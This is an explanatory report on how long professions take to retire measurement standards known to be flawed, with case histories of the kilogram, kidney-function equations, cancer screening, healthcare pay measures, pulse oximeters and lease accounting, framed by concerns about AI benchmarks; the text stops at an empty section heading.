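# How long professional communities take to retire a measurement standard known to be flawed

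## What does it mean to retire a flawed measurement standard, and how is the time counted?

A measurement standard is a measure, formula, test or threshold that a profession agrees to use to quantify something. Examples include the formula a bank uses to estimate how much it could lose in a day, an intelligence test, an accounting rule for valuing a debt, and the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram for 130 years. Professions are reluctant to give up a shared standard because it lets strangers compare results, sign contracts and enforce rules. Still, they fairly often find that a standard misleads. Some then drop it within a few years, while others keep using it for decades after the fault is widely known.

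How long it takes to retire a flawed standard now matters to people who make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to write tests of AI models into laws and official codes while researchers are still finding faults in the tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). Almost every benchmark had a weakness in the link between what it claimed to measure and its score, and the reviewers warn that such weaknesses can leave policy without solid evidence. If a test written into a rule turns out to be faulty, someone has to notice, decide and amend the rule. Older professions have gone through this process many times, and their records give some idea of how long it takes.

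Metrologists, who study measurement, use the term more narrowly. JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.1 measurement standard*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, limits it to a reference with a stated value and uncertainty, such as a 1 kg weight certified to within 3 micrograms. The vocabulary also notes that French has two words for what English calls a standard, *étalon* for a reference of this kind and *norme* for a written specification. The wider sense covers both, which is useful because the flaw is often in one and the obstacle to fixing it in the other. For example, a formula may be easy to improve while the contract or statute that names it is hard to amend.

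### How a standard can be flawed

The worst case is a standard that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They developed formal ways to assess it because nobody can check a personality score against the personality directly. They look at whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the thing being measured, whether the score predicts later performance, and whether it rises and falls with tests of similar things and only with those.

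Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any link between these can fail. For example, if the questions come from an exam taken without calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score will not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Only 53.4% of the 445 articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, including for "harmlessness".

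Physical scientists face a milder form of the same demand. According to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the vocabulary now defines the object of a measurement as the "quantity intended to be measured", so the analyst has to decide what that quantity is before starting.

A standard can also measure the right quantity with a consistent bias. The makers of the first kilogram, at the end of the eighteenth century, meant it to equal the mass of a litre of water at its greatest density. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) reports that later measurements put that density at 999.972 kilograms per cubic metre, not the 1,000 the design assumed, an error of 28 parts per million. This kind of bias is easier to handle than measuring the wrong quantity, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it. It becomes a problem when the error is unknown or changes over time.

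Other standards work well when a profession adopts them, then stop working because the people or systems under test adapt. A school judged by its exam results, for example, teaches to the exam. Published test questions can end up in the text from which the next AI model learns, which researchers call contamination, so the model may answer correctly from memory. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, which raises this risk. Models also improve until their scores cluster near the maximum and the test no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Such flaws are hard to date because the test was sound at first and got worse gradually.

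### What counts as retirement

A profession that learns of a flaw in a standard can correct the numbers or tolerate the flaw instead of retiring the standard. Metrologists corrected for the water error by raising the recorded volumes of the early kilogram weights by 28 parts per million. They never corrected those volumes for a separate error in the formula for water's thermal expansion, which reaches 12 parts per million at 20 °C. Davis regards this as tolerable because an uncertainty below 18 parts per million keeps the air-buoyancy correction accurate to a microgram.

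A standard is retired when the body in charge withdraws its official status from a stated day, with or without a successor. A new version with the same name and purpose retires the old one only if it removes the defect and the old version loses its official status. If the revision keeps the defect, the count continues. A profession can also stop recommending a standard without forbidding or replacing it. This is easy to mistake for retirement, but practitioners and software suppliers can keep using the old formula for as long as they like.

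### The four dates

Four dates describe most cases. The *flaw date* is when a published study or official report first showed the defect that later justified retirement; a suspicion does not count. The *decision date* is when the body in charge formally decided to replace or drop the standard, and the *effective date* is when that decision became binding or was due to apply. The *half-use date* is when use fell to half its level before the decision. It can come before the effective date, if practitioners move early, or long after it, and in some fields nobody has collected the figures needed to determine it. Use after the effective date is *residual use*.

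Unless otherwise specified, retirement time is the time from the flaw date to the effective date. If a flawed standard is still in force, we know only its minimum retirement time, and statisticians call such a case censored.

The time counted depends on the choice of end points. Medical researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach the clinic. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the figure to three estimates that agreed by coincidence, since each had timed something different. One ran from original research to implementation, one followed citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns, and one ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale. The first estimate was a sum of other people's averages, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for the spread in one component (6 to 13 years), the total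 ranged from 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers they reviewed had timed the process all the way to use in practice.

These differences affect decisions. A British study of cardiovascular research estimated a yearly return of 9% from better health, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rises to 13% with a lag of 10 years and falls to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

A claim about how quickly a standard was retired has to name its start and end dates, because no single interval is the true one. The time from when the flaw becomes known to the decision is how long the responsible body took to accept the evidence or find something better. The time from the decision to the effective date gives users notice, and how long the old standard stays in use after that depends on how far they comply.

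### A worked example: the kilogram

The kilogram is a convenient case because it concerns one object under one set of authorities who documented each step. From 1889, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. The bureau compared the prototype with official copies and used the copies to calibrate the weights that member countries held.

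Staff who began a comparison in 1939 were the first to raise the possibility that the prototype had lost some tens of micrograms. War interrupted the work, and when they resumed in 1946 they cleaned all the weights without recording the effect, which made the evidence less clear. The third verification, from 1988 to 1992, was much more precise. Most of the official copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype in a century, or 5 parts in 100 million. Many of the countries' own weights had apparently gained mass too, as 22 of the 27 other prototypes compared had grown heavier. The metrologist Terry Quinn published the trend in 1991, before the verification was complete.

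The prototype could not be wrong, because its mass was a kilogram by definition, and comparing it with its copies could not show which had changed. CIPM (1993), the international committee that supervises the bureau, conceded that no definite conclusion about the prototype's stability was possible, but asked laboratories to work towards a definition based on fundamental or atomic constants. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the assembly of member states, took up the request in CGPM (1995). Its better-known later resolution, CGPM (1999), asked laboratories to "continue their efforts", so 1999 is a late date to start counting from.

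Finding a replacement took much longer than asking for one. Two methods could link a mass to the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics. The Kibble balance (then called the watt balance) sets an object's weight against an electromagnetic force, and the X-ray crystal density method adds up the masses of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. One proposal would have redefined the kilogram as early as 2007. CCM (2005), the committee of specialists in mass, responded with a list of conditions and noted that existing experiments still disagreed by up to 1 part in a million. On a kilogram that is 1,000 micrograms, twenty times the drift that had caused the worry, so redefining it then would have increased the uncertainty.

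CCM (2010) tightened the conditions. At least three independent experiments, using both methods, had to reach an uncertainty of 5 parts in 100 million (50 micrograms) or better, at least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million, and the results had to agree at the 95% confidence level. CCM (2013) kept the two numerical limits and required "consistent" values. It also required the most direct comparison possible with the prototype, and procedures for passing on the new unit that had been tested.

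The 2014 comparison unexpectedly showed that the official copies had moved by an average of only 1 microgram against the prototype since the previous verification, so the trend that had started the process had not continued. However, the bureau's working weights, which it relied on because the prototype was too precious for everyday use, had lost mass without anyone noticing the full extent. As a result, the unit it had been supplying to the world was off by 35 micrograms.

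By 2017 the committee was ready to go ahead. CCM (2017) listed the conditions as met, but the list no longer included the word "consistent", and the committee acknowledged that the most precise recent results failed a chi-squared test, which checks whether measurements differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) puts the largest differences at four standard uncertainties. Although the results still met both numerical limits after the task group that fixed the constant's value widened every uncertainty by a factor of 1.7 to account for the disagreement, the committee had relaxed one of its own conditions at the last step.

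The General Conference voted on 16 November 2018. CGPM (2018) declared the definition of 1889 "abrogated" with effect from 20 May 2019. The years to retirement then depend on where one starts and stops:

| Starting point | To the vote (2018) | To the new definition (2019) | To the end of the prototype's role in calibration (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939, first suspicion | 79 | 80 | 82 |
| 1991, first published evidence | 27 | 28 | 30 |
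| 1993, first official call for a new definition | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| 1999, the later call | 19 | 20 | 22 |

Under the definitions above, the flaw date is 1991 and the retirement time is 28 years. Counting from the 1999 resolution instead gives 20 years, and counting from 1939 gives 80.

The last column is there because the prototype stayed in use after its abrogation. According to Stock and Davidson, calibrations still relied on it until February 2021, and the bureau continued to treat it as exactly 1 kg, now with an uncertainty of 10 micrograms. Because every country's weights are calibrated through the same chain, they all changed over on the same day, which puts the half-use date about twenty months after the effective date.

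Since then laboratories have worked from a "consensus value", an average over the experiments, which specialists still state as an offset from the mass unit the bureau maintains based on the prototype. The offset was 2 micrograms in 2021, 7 in 2023 and 12 from March 2026. The latest calculation gave about 15, but the committee limits each change to 5 micrograms so that the world's mass scale does not shift abruptly.

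The CCM plans to drop the averaged consensus value once the separate experiments agree well enough for each laboratory to rely on its own, according to its *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), but it has set no date. In the 2021 comparison, the Canadian and German results differed by 50 micrograms, as much as the drift that had discredited the prototype. In the 2024 comparison, the gap was 28 micrograms.

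## How long did medicine take to drop flawed clinical measures?

A decision about the kilogram reaches every country's weights through a single chain of calibration, but when a medical society recommends a better formula, thousands of laboratories and clinics each decide when to adopt it. Usually nobody counts how many have switched. American kidney medicine is an exception because pathologists surveyed laboratories before and after a change to the formula for kidney function. We can therefore compare a reform that spread quickly with an earlier one that barely spread.

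### A kidney formula with race in it

The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much blood the kidneys clean each minute. A rate below 60 millilitres per minute is one of the two signs that define chronic kidney disease (the other is persistent protein in the urine). Doctors use lower rates to help decide when to refer a patient to a specialist, how much of a drug is safe and who qualifies for a transplant. Measuring the rate directly requires injecting a marker substance and taking repeated samples, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. High creatinine suggests poor filtering, but muscular people also make more of it, so the equations include age and sex as rough stand-ins for muscle.

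From 1999 the main American equations also included race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the race term to the first widely used equation, which came out of the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study. The equation's developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. Researchers simplified the equation in 2000 and refined it in 2006. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate equation but kept the race term. The term raised a Black patient's result by 21.2% in the MDRD equation and by 15.9% in the 2009 one, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*.

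For a patient whose creatinine is above a cut-off *k* (0.9 milligrams per decilitre for men, 0.7 for women), the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ *k*)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Doubling the creatinine cuts the estimate by 57%, each year of age takes off 0.7%, and the last term adds about 16% for anyone whose record says "Black". The 2021 equation has nearly the same form without that term:

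eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ *k*)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

*National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) includes a table that shows what this means for a patient. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, the 2009 equation gives 62 if he is Black and 54 if he is not, so he falls below the line for kidney disease only if he is not Black. The 2021 equation gives 56 in both cases.

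Black participants in the early studies did have a higher measured GFR, on average, than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine. Critics objected to how the developers had used this difference to justify a race term. *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations* (Bonislawski, 2022) reports clinicians' complaints that the evidence came from a few small studies. Race is also a social category, so two clerks may record the same patient differently, and a person of mixed ancestry may get either of two results. Above all, a higher estimate makes a patient look healthier, which delays treatment. The health news outlet STAT, in an article that The Hill carried in 2022, put the delay before Black patients became eligible for a transplant at about two years.

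In 2019 several US organisations began to reconsider the race term, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. Some hospitals dropped it at once and gave everyone the non-Black result. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. Over ten months it took testimony from patients and clinicians and compared 26 ways of estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR). *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) lists its six criteria: accuracy against measured GFR, availability of the test, ease of implementation, the diversity of the people behind the equation, consequences for care and research, and whether the approach centred on patients. On 23 September 2021 the task force recommended that all US laboratories switch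 immediately to the new CKD-EPI equation.

It is hard to say when the flaw became known. The measure was retired because it treated a social category as a biological quantity, which was visible in the 1999 equation without any experiment. The most defensible date is 2019, when organised reconsideration began, and the recommendation came two years later. By 2019 the term for that category had been in use for twenty years.

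### Whether the replacement is more accurate

Critics of the reform say that the 2021 equation is less accurate than the one it replaced, for both Black and non-Black patients. We can check this using the developers' test of the equations on 4,050 people (579 of them Black) from 12 studies, whose GFR had also been measured directly.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR, Black | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR, non-Black |
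|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, race term simply deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Critics are right that the new creatinine equation does worse for non-Black patients, both on typical error and on the share of estimates within 30% of the true value, the usual margin for clinical decisions. For Black patients, the typical error is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction, and slightly more estimates fall within that margin. The gap between the groups clearly widened, from 3.2 to 7.6 millilitres per minute. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, the fullest statement of the case against the reform, bases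 its argument on this gap. An estimate of 75 meant essentially the same true rate in Black and non-Black patients under the 2009 equation, but not under the 2021 equation.

Defenders of the change reply that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An estimate that is slightly too low sends a Black patient to a specialist sooner, while one that is too high delays the referral. But a low estimate can also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or cut its dose. Jonathan Genzen, who chairs the clinical chemistry committee of the College of American Pathologists, told STAT that the estimate varies from person to person by several times as much as the race term ever changed it.

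An equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, is more accurate for both Black and non-Black patients than either equation based on creatinine alone (last row of the table). But in 2019 only 2% of 3,900 US laboratories ran the cystatin C test themselves, and most of the others sent samples away. Most patients are therefore assessed with the creatinine-only equation. With that equation, the profession accepted a loss of accuracy for non-Black patients in return for using the same formula for everyone. By the developers' estimate, the switch raises the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, about 600,000 more people, and lowers the share of other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%, about 3 million fewer.

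The second row covers hospitals that deleted the race term without waiting for the rest of the equation to be refitted. This left Black patients' results 7.1 too low, twice the error of the refitted equation.

### How fast laboratories switched

In March 2022, six months after the recommendation, the College of American Pathologists sent a questionnaire to the 6,317 laboratories in its quality-testing scheme for general chemistry. Robeznieks reports in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* that 68% replied. Of those, 76.9% knew of the new equations and 30.3% had adopted them. More than half of the laboratories that had not switched were unsure when they would.

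A reply rate of 68% is high for a survey of this kind, but Genzen estimated that the scheme covers only about 11% of eligible American laboratories and 30% of hospital laboratories. The laboratories outside it are mostly small, including many in doctors' offices, and small laboratories in the survey were less likely to have heard of the new equations or adopted them. John Arthur, a kidney specialist at the University of Arkansas, also suspected that laboratories which had already switched were more willing to reply. These biases would both raise the survey's figure, so the true share of laboratories using the new equations in March 2022 was probably below 30%.

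Genzen, Souers and colleagues surveyed laboratories again the next year and found that 65.8% had switched to the 2021 equation (*An Update on Reported Adoption of 2021 CKD-EPI Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, 2023). Only 7.3% had adopted the version with cystatin C.

A few companies do much of the testing, so counting laboratories understates how quickly the change reached patients. LabCorp switched in February 2022 and Quest Diagnostics in July 2022, and together they account for over 40% of US test volume. By late October 2022, 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database covering 167 million American patients used the new equation. Use of the equation therefore reached half of reports no more than thirteen months after the decision, and half of laboratories sometime between March 2022 and the 2023 survey.

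The task force's recommendation was not binding, but bodies with power over laboratories soon turned it into a rule. The Veterans Administration told all its laboratories to switch by 1 April 2022. The national organ transplant network barred race-based formulas from July 2022 and later required hospitals to recalculate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had held back. Such corrections of past results are rare when a standard is retired. It also helped that the people who maintain the codes laboratories use to label test results issued new ones within days, although the process normally takes at least six months. Charles and colleagues, who report this part of the history, work for the National Kidney Foundation and are describing their own campaign.

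The remaining delay came from routine work. A laboratory has to validate the new equation, reprogram its software and the link to patients' electronic records, warn doctors that results will shift, and often get approval from a hospital board. Miller and colleagues advise laboratories not to plot new results on the same trend line as old ones, because the change of equation could look like a sudden improvement or decline in a patient's kidney function.

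Some laboratories were apparently still switching to the 2021 equation four and a half years after it was recommended. A template letter of April 2026 from the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan, with blanks for a laboratory's name and a date, announces the switch. It also covers a change from reporting "below 60" to reporting an actual number. Laboratories using the MDRD equation, which dates from the early 2000s, do not report exact figures above 60 because the equation is not meant for that range. The letter therefore seems to be aimed at laboratories still using that equation, but it gives no count of them.

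The European federation of laboratory medicine backs a different equation, EKFC, developed by a European consortium, according to Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and Ortiz (2025) in *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation*. They applied it to 216,637 adults in Madrid and found that 13.4% had a low GFR, compared with 9.6% under the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. So a standard can be retired in one country and remain the usual choice in others, whose professions may choose a different successor.

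### The upgrade that nobody fought over

Laboratories adopted the 2021 equation much faster than the 2009 one. The 2021 equation reached two thirds of laboratories in less than two years. The 2009 equation was better than the others in use, had no obvious opponents, and was recommended by clinical guidelines. Yet ten years later, in a 2019 survey of 6,200 laboratories that Miller and colleagues cite, only 34% of those reporting an estimated GFR used it. Another 43% used the 2006 version of the MDRD equation, and 23% used formulas that do not work properly with modern creatinine tests.

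Accuracy alone seems to have been a weak motive for laboratories to change equations. The 2009 equation was better mainly for certain groups of patients, and adopting it took the same validation, reprogramming and retraining as the 2021 change. The later change came with a public charge of racial bias, and then with orders from national bodies. The task force told laboratories to replace both the MDRD equation and the 2009 one, so most laboratories dropped the MDRD equation as a side effect of a campaign about race, twelve years after a more accurate one was published.

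An even older formula has survived both changes. In 1976 Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault published a way to estimate how fast the kidneys clear creatinine:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for women

Laboratories have since standardised their creatinine tests, which had tended to read high, and Miller and colleagues class the formula among those that do not suit the standardised tests. If a standardised test reads 10% lower for the same blood, the formula's estimate of kidney function rises by 11%, and a doctor may prescribe too much of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Pharmacists still use the formula to set doses because drug makers used it in their dosing studies and wrote its thresholds into the instructions for their drugs. Replacing it would mean redoing or reinterpreting those studies for each drug.

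Dated in the way this comparison requires, the formulas look like this:

| Formula | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations with a race term | 2019 | September 2021 | April 2022 for veterans' hospitals, July 2022 for transplant centres, none for other laboratories | By October 2022 counted by reports, by 2023 counted by laboratories |
| MDRD equation | 2009 | September 2021 | As above | Probably by 2023 |
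| Cockcroft-Gault, for drug doses | About 2006, when researchers refitted the MDRD equation to standardised tests | None | None | Not reached, as far as anyone has measured |

If the first binding rule marks the date of retirement, the race term took three years to retire and the MDRD equation took thirteen. Cockcroft-Gault has still not been retired after at least twenty years. All three are used to estimate kidney function from the same blood test, so the difficulty of the science cannot explain why the times differ.

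### Screening tests that doctors should have stopped

Kidney laboratories are easy to survey because each uses one formula for all its patients. Most medical habits are harder to count, as a study of cancer screening shows. The study covers the practice of testing people who won't benefit, rather than flaws in the tests themselves. A smear test detects the same cells at 70 as at 40, but using it on a 70-year-old woman with a clean record is a mistake. The study is still useful here because it measures the time from first evidence to halved use, which few other researchers have attempted.

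*Time to de-implementation of low-value cancer screening practices* (LeLaurin, Pluta and colleagues, 2025) examines the six cancer screening practices that had a D grade in 2023 from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care. A D means that the panel advises against a service because it has no net benefit or does more harm than good. For each practice, the researchers measured the time from the landmark study behind the recommendation, or from the latest supporting publication if there was no single landmark, until use had fallen by 50% in nationally representative data. They also noted when the panel issued its advice. The 50% threshold is a convention they took from Khan, Chambers and Neta, who had used it to measure adoption and found that useful cancer practices take 13 to 21 years to reach half of the people they are meant for.

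| Practice | Key evidence | Advice against it | Use halved | Years from evidence to halved use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening under 21 | 2009 | 2012 | 2013 | 4 |
| Cervical screening over 65 | 2000 | 2003 | 2016 | 16 |
| Prostate blood test at 70 and over | 2009 | 2012 | Not reached | More than 14 |
| Ovarian, thyroid, testicular and pancreatic screening | 1993 to 1995 | 1996 to 2004 | Unknown | Unknown |

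The four-year result for young women is the fastest in the study, but conditions were favourable because few of them were having the test to begin with. Among women aged 18 to 20, the rate fell from 8.3% in 2011 to 3.0% in 2013 in one national sample, and to 2.4% in another study of three large health systems. The main society of American obstetricians had also told its members in 2009 to wait until patients were 21 to start testing, three years before the panel did. Since the figures start in 2011, they miss any drop that followed the society's advice, and use may have halved before 2013.

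Women over 65 had been having smear tests for decades, and stopping took sixteen years, four times as long. Medicare claims show that testing fell from 19.0% in 2002 to 9.4% in 2016, a drop of just over half, which narrowly meets the threshold. Some of the remaining tests were appropriate, because the advice exempts women without adequate earlier screening, and the claims do not identify them. The sixteen-year figure is therefore uncertain, and it rests on a single study.

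Prostate screening fell slightly and then rose. Among men aged 70 to 74 in Medicare's private plans, 37.0% had the blood test in 2011, 32.8% in 2015 and 50.3% in 2019. Rates among men 75 and over followed the same pattern at a lower level. In 2022, about 30% of men aged 70 or older still had the test, which the panel advises against.

The panel's changing advice may explain part of this. It advised against the test for all men in 1996, called the evidence insufficient in 2002, advised against it from age 75 in 2008 and for all men again in 2012, and in 2018 advised against it only from age 70. Specialist societies disagreed with the panel for much of that time. LeLaurin and colleagues add that patients resist giving up a familiar test more than starting one later, which would also fit the contrast between younger and older women.

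For the other four practices, nobody has collected national figures from before and after the advice. The available data suggest that the habits persisted. In a 2012 survey, 28% of women's primary care doctors admitted to inappropriate ovarian screening, and in a 2016 survey, 58% of gynaecologists said they regularly recommended it, twenty years after the panel first objected. The paper calls for better surveillance. The missing data also limit comparisons such as this one, because the cases with dates are those that somebody had a reason to track, and the untracked ones may well be slower.

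The panel itself was fairly quick, usually issuing its advice two or three years after the key evidence. Testicular screening took nine years, and that change came from a new grading system, not new findings. Most of the sixteen years for older women passed after the decision, whereas for the kilogram most of the time was spent finding a replacement.

### Measures tied to payment

Laboratories and doctors use their own judgement about kidney equations and screening. Hospitals and clinicians have less freedom when a government programme grades them on a measure and adjusts their pay, and a flaw in the measure then affects treatment directly.

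The best-known American example is a measure used to grade hospitals, the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. It was adopted because studies of older patients had found fewer deaths among those treated early. Emergency doctors objected that pneumonia is often hard to recognise in the first few hours. Later hospital studies found that staff rushing to meet the target gave antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia. Because antibiotics can cause harm and breed resistance, a hospital could improve its score by giving some patients worse care.

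The programmes first relaxed the limit to six hours and later withdrew the measure. The longer limit reduced the pressure on staff but did not fix the flaw, because the score still rewarded speed before diagnosis. The measure's retirement therefore dates from its withdrawal.

Valuck, Sampsel and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Quality Measure Maintenance*, followed a smaller fault month by month. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, adjusts clinicians' pay partly according to their scores in its Merit-based Incentive Payment System. Two of the system's measures recorded whether clinicians had prescribed one of two established types of drug to patients with weakened hearts. In July 2015 US regulators approved a new type, sacubitril/valsartan, and in May 2016 the American heart associations strongly recommended it as an alternative. The measures did not mention it,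 so a clinician who followed the new guideline could be scored as if they had prescribed nothing.

One of the two measures existed in two formats, and Medicare corrected them at different times. The managers of the version that draws on electronic health records added the new drug to its code list in time for 2017 reporting. Clinicians report the other version through a registry. The organisation in charge of the measure asked its expert panel about changing that version, and the panel judged a change premature in late 2016. Medicare added a clarifying note only in the autumn of 2017, for 2018 reporting, about a year and a half after the guideline. In the meantime, some clinicians may have inaccurately recorded a medical reason for not prescribing the old drugs, and others had wrong scores.

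This was an easy correction, since nobody disputed that the new drug belonged in the measure permanently. It still missed a reporting year because Medicare revises its measures through annual rule-making and the bodies that own the measures follow their own schedules. Novartis, which makes the drug, paid for the study and employed one of its authors, so it had an interest in showing that the delay mattered. But the dates are a matter of record, and the authors acknowledge that they do not know how many other measures have the same problem.

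### A device that reads too high

Some flawed measures stay in use because they are built into equipment. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Hospital staff use the number to decide who needs oxygen or closer care. Because skin pigment affects the light, the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin, and staff can miss that a patient is short of oxygen.

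In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin found that, among patients on ventilators, pulse oximeters made larger errors in Black patients than in white patients. The finding did little to change practice. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples in a much larger group of hospital patients. The device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

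If the flaw in oximeters is dated to 1990, they went at least thirty years without being retired, longer than the kilogram took to go from the first published evidence of its flaw to a new definition. A hospital that learns of the bias cannot correct it by changing a line of software, as a laboratory can with a formula, because the size of the error differs between patients and devices. Replacements have to come from the manufacturers.

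## How long did accounting take to replace rules known to misstate debts and loan losses?

Laboratories could put off a new kidney formula for years, but when an accounting board replaces a rule, every company it covers must change over by a set date. Most of the delay therefore comes before that date. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them on listed companies. Much of the rest of the world follows rules written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London.

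### How a lease can be a debt

A company that needs a machine can borrow the money to buy it, or it can lease one. Suppose the lease runs for ten years, cannot be cancelled and costs 100 at the end of each year. The company has promised 1,000 in total, but money due in ten years is worth less than money due today. At an interest rate of 6%, the payments have a present value of:

100 × (1 − 1.06^−10) ÷ 0.06 = 736

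A bank that lent 736 today at 6% would collect the same ten payments, so the company owes as much under the lease as it would under the loan. The old rules put the loan on the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, but usually left the lease off it. A company with the lease, other loans of 500 and shareholders' equity of 500 would therefore have reported debts equal to its equity. With the lease included, its debts would have been 1,236, about two and a half times its equity.

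The old rules sorted leases into two categories. Accountants treated a capital lease (a finance lease outside the United States) as a purchase on credit and recorded both the asset and the debt. They treated an operating lease as rent, recording each payment as an expense and listing future payments only in the notes to the accounts. Under the American standard of 1976, a lease was a capital lease if it transferred ownership, gave the company an option to buy at a bargain price, lasted at least 75% of the asset's life, or had payments with a present value of at least 90% of the asset's value. Accountants called the two percentages "bright lines".

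Suppose the machine is worth 810 and will last fifteen years. The ten-year lease covers only 67% of the machine's life, but the present value of the rent, 736, is 90.9% of the machine's value, so the lease is a capital lease and 736 goes on the balance sheet. If the parties cut the rent from 100 to 99, the present value falls to 729, just under 90% of the machine's value, and nothing goes on the balance sheet.

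In a 2005 report, SEC staff described an industry of lawyers, bankers, accountants and other advisers who designed leases to produce whichever accounting a client wanted. They said the 1976 lease rule would have had a better reputation if companies had still been signing the kind of leases that existed when FASB wrote it. Much of the flaw therefore developed after adoption, as companies adapted their leases to the rule.

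### From a proposal in 1962 to a rule in 2016

American accountants had worried about leases since at least 1949, when a committee of their institute warned that long leases were often a substitute for buying property with a mortgage and asked companies to disclose them. The IASB staff paper *History of Lease Accounting* (2007) describes a 1962 study for the same institute, in which John Myers reported that few companies met the disclosure requirement and hardly any recorded leases that were in effect purchases. He argued that every lease gives the company a right to use property, and that this right is an asset even if it is much less than ownership. He therefore proposed that accountants stop asking whether a lease resembles a purchase and put all leases on the balance sheet at the present value of their payments.

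The Accounting Principles Board, which then wrote the American rules, rejected this in 1964. Accountants don't record a contract that neither side has carried out, such as an order for goods due next year, and the board saw an ordinary lease as such a contract. Critics replied that the owner has done its part once it hands over the property, so only the payments remain. The two sides still disagreed when FASB took over the subject in the 1970s. Some FASB members agreed with Myers but voted for the 1976 standard because it was clearer than the old rules and would bring more leases onto the balance sheet. The IASB's predecessor issued a very similar standard in 1982, without the fixed percentages.

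In 1996 the G4+1, a group of standard setters from five English-speaking countries and the international body, called the distinction between operating and finance leases arbitrary and unsatisfactory because it left material debts off balance sheets. The IASB's predecessor, which was then revising its own lease standard, believed that its definitions of an asset and a liability would bring most leases onto the balance sheet, but it left the question for later. In 1999 a second G4+1 report proposed how to put the change into practice, but the 2003 revision of the international standard again left the basic approach alone.

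The push came from outside the profession. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which ordered the SEC to study obligations that companies kept off their balance sheets. SEC staff examined the filings of 200 companies and scaled up the results to about 10,100. They estimated that American companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion of payments under operating leases, more than 25 times the amount under capital leases. The estimate did not discount future payments. The staff's illustration showed that discounting at 8% would reduce the total to 80% if payments were spread evenly over five years and to 67% over ten, so the missing debt was probably nearer $0.8 to $1 trillion. The staff recommended a new standard, and the two boards started a joint project in 2006.

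The IASB issued its new standard in January 2016 and FASB followed in February. The years to retirement in the United States depend on the starting point:

| Starting point | To the new standard (2016) | To its start for public companies (2019) | To its start for private companies (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, Myers's proposal | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| 1996, G4+1 report | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| 2005, SEC staff report | 11 | 14 | 17 |

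The most defensible date for when the flaw was known is 1996, because by then standard setters themselves had published the case against the rule. Myers had earlier identified the missing debts and proposed nearly the same remedy, but the rule-makers of his time disagreed with him on principle, and the bright lines did not yet exist. Counting from 1996, the old standard took 23 years to retire for public companies and 26 for private ones.

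### The steps a standard setter has to take

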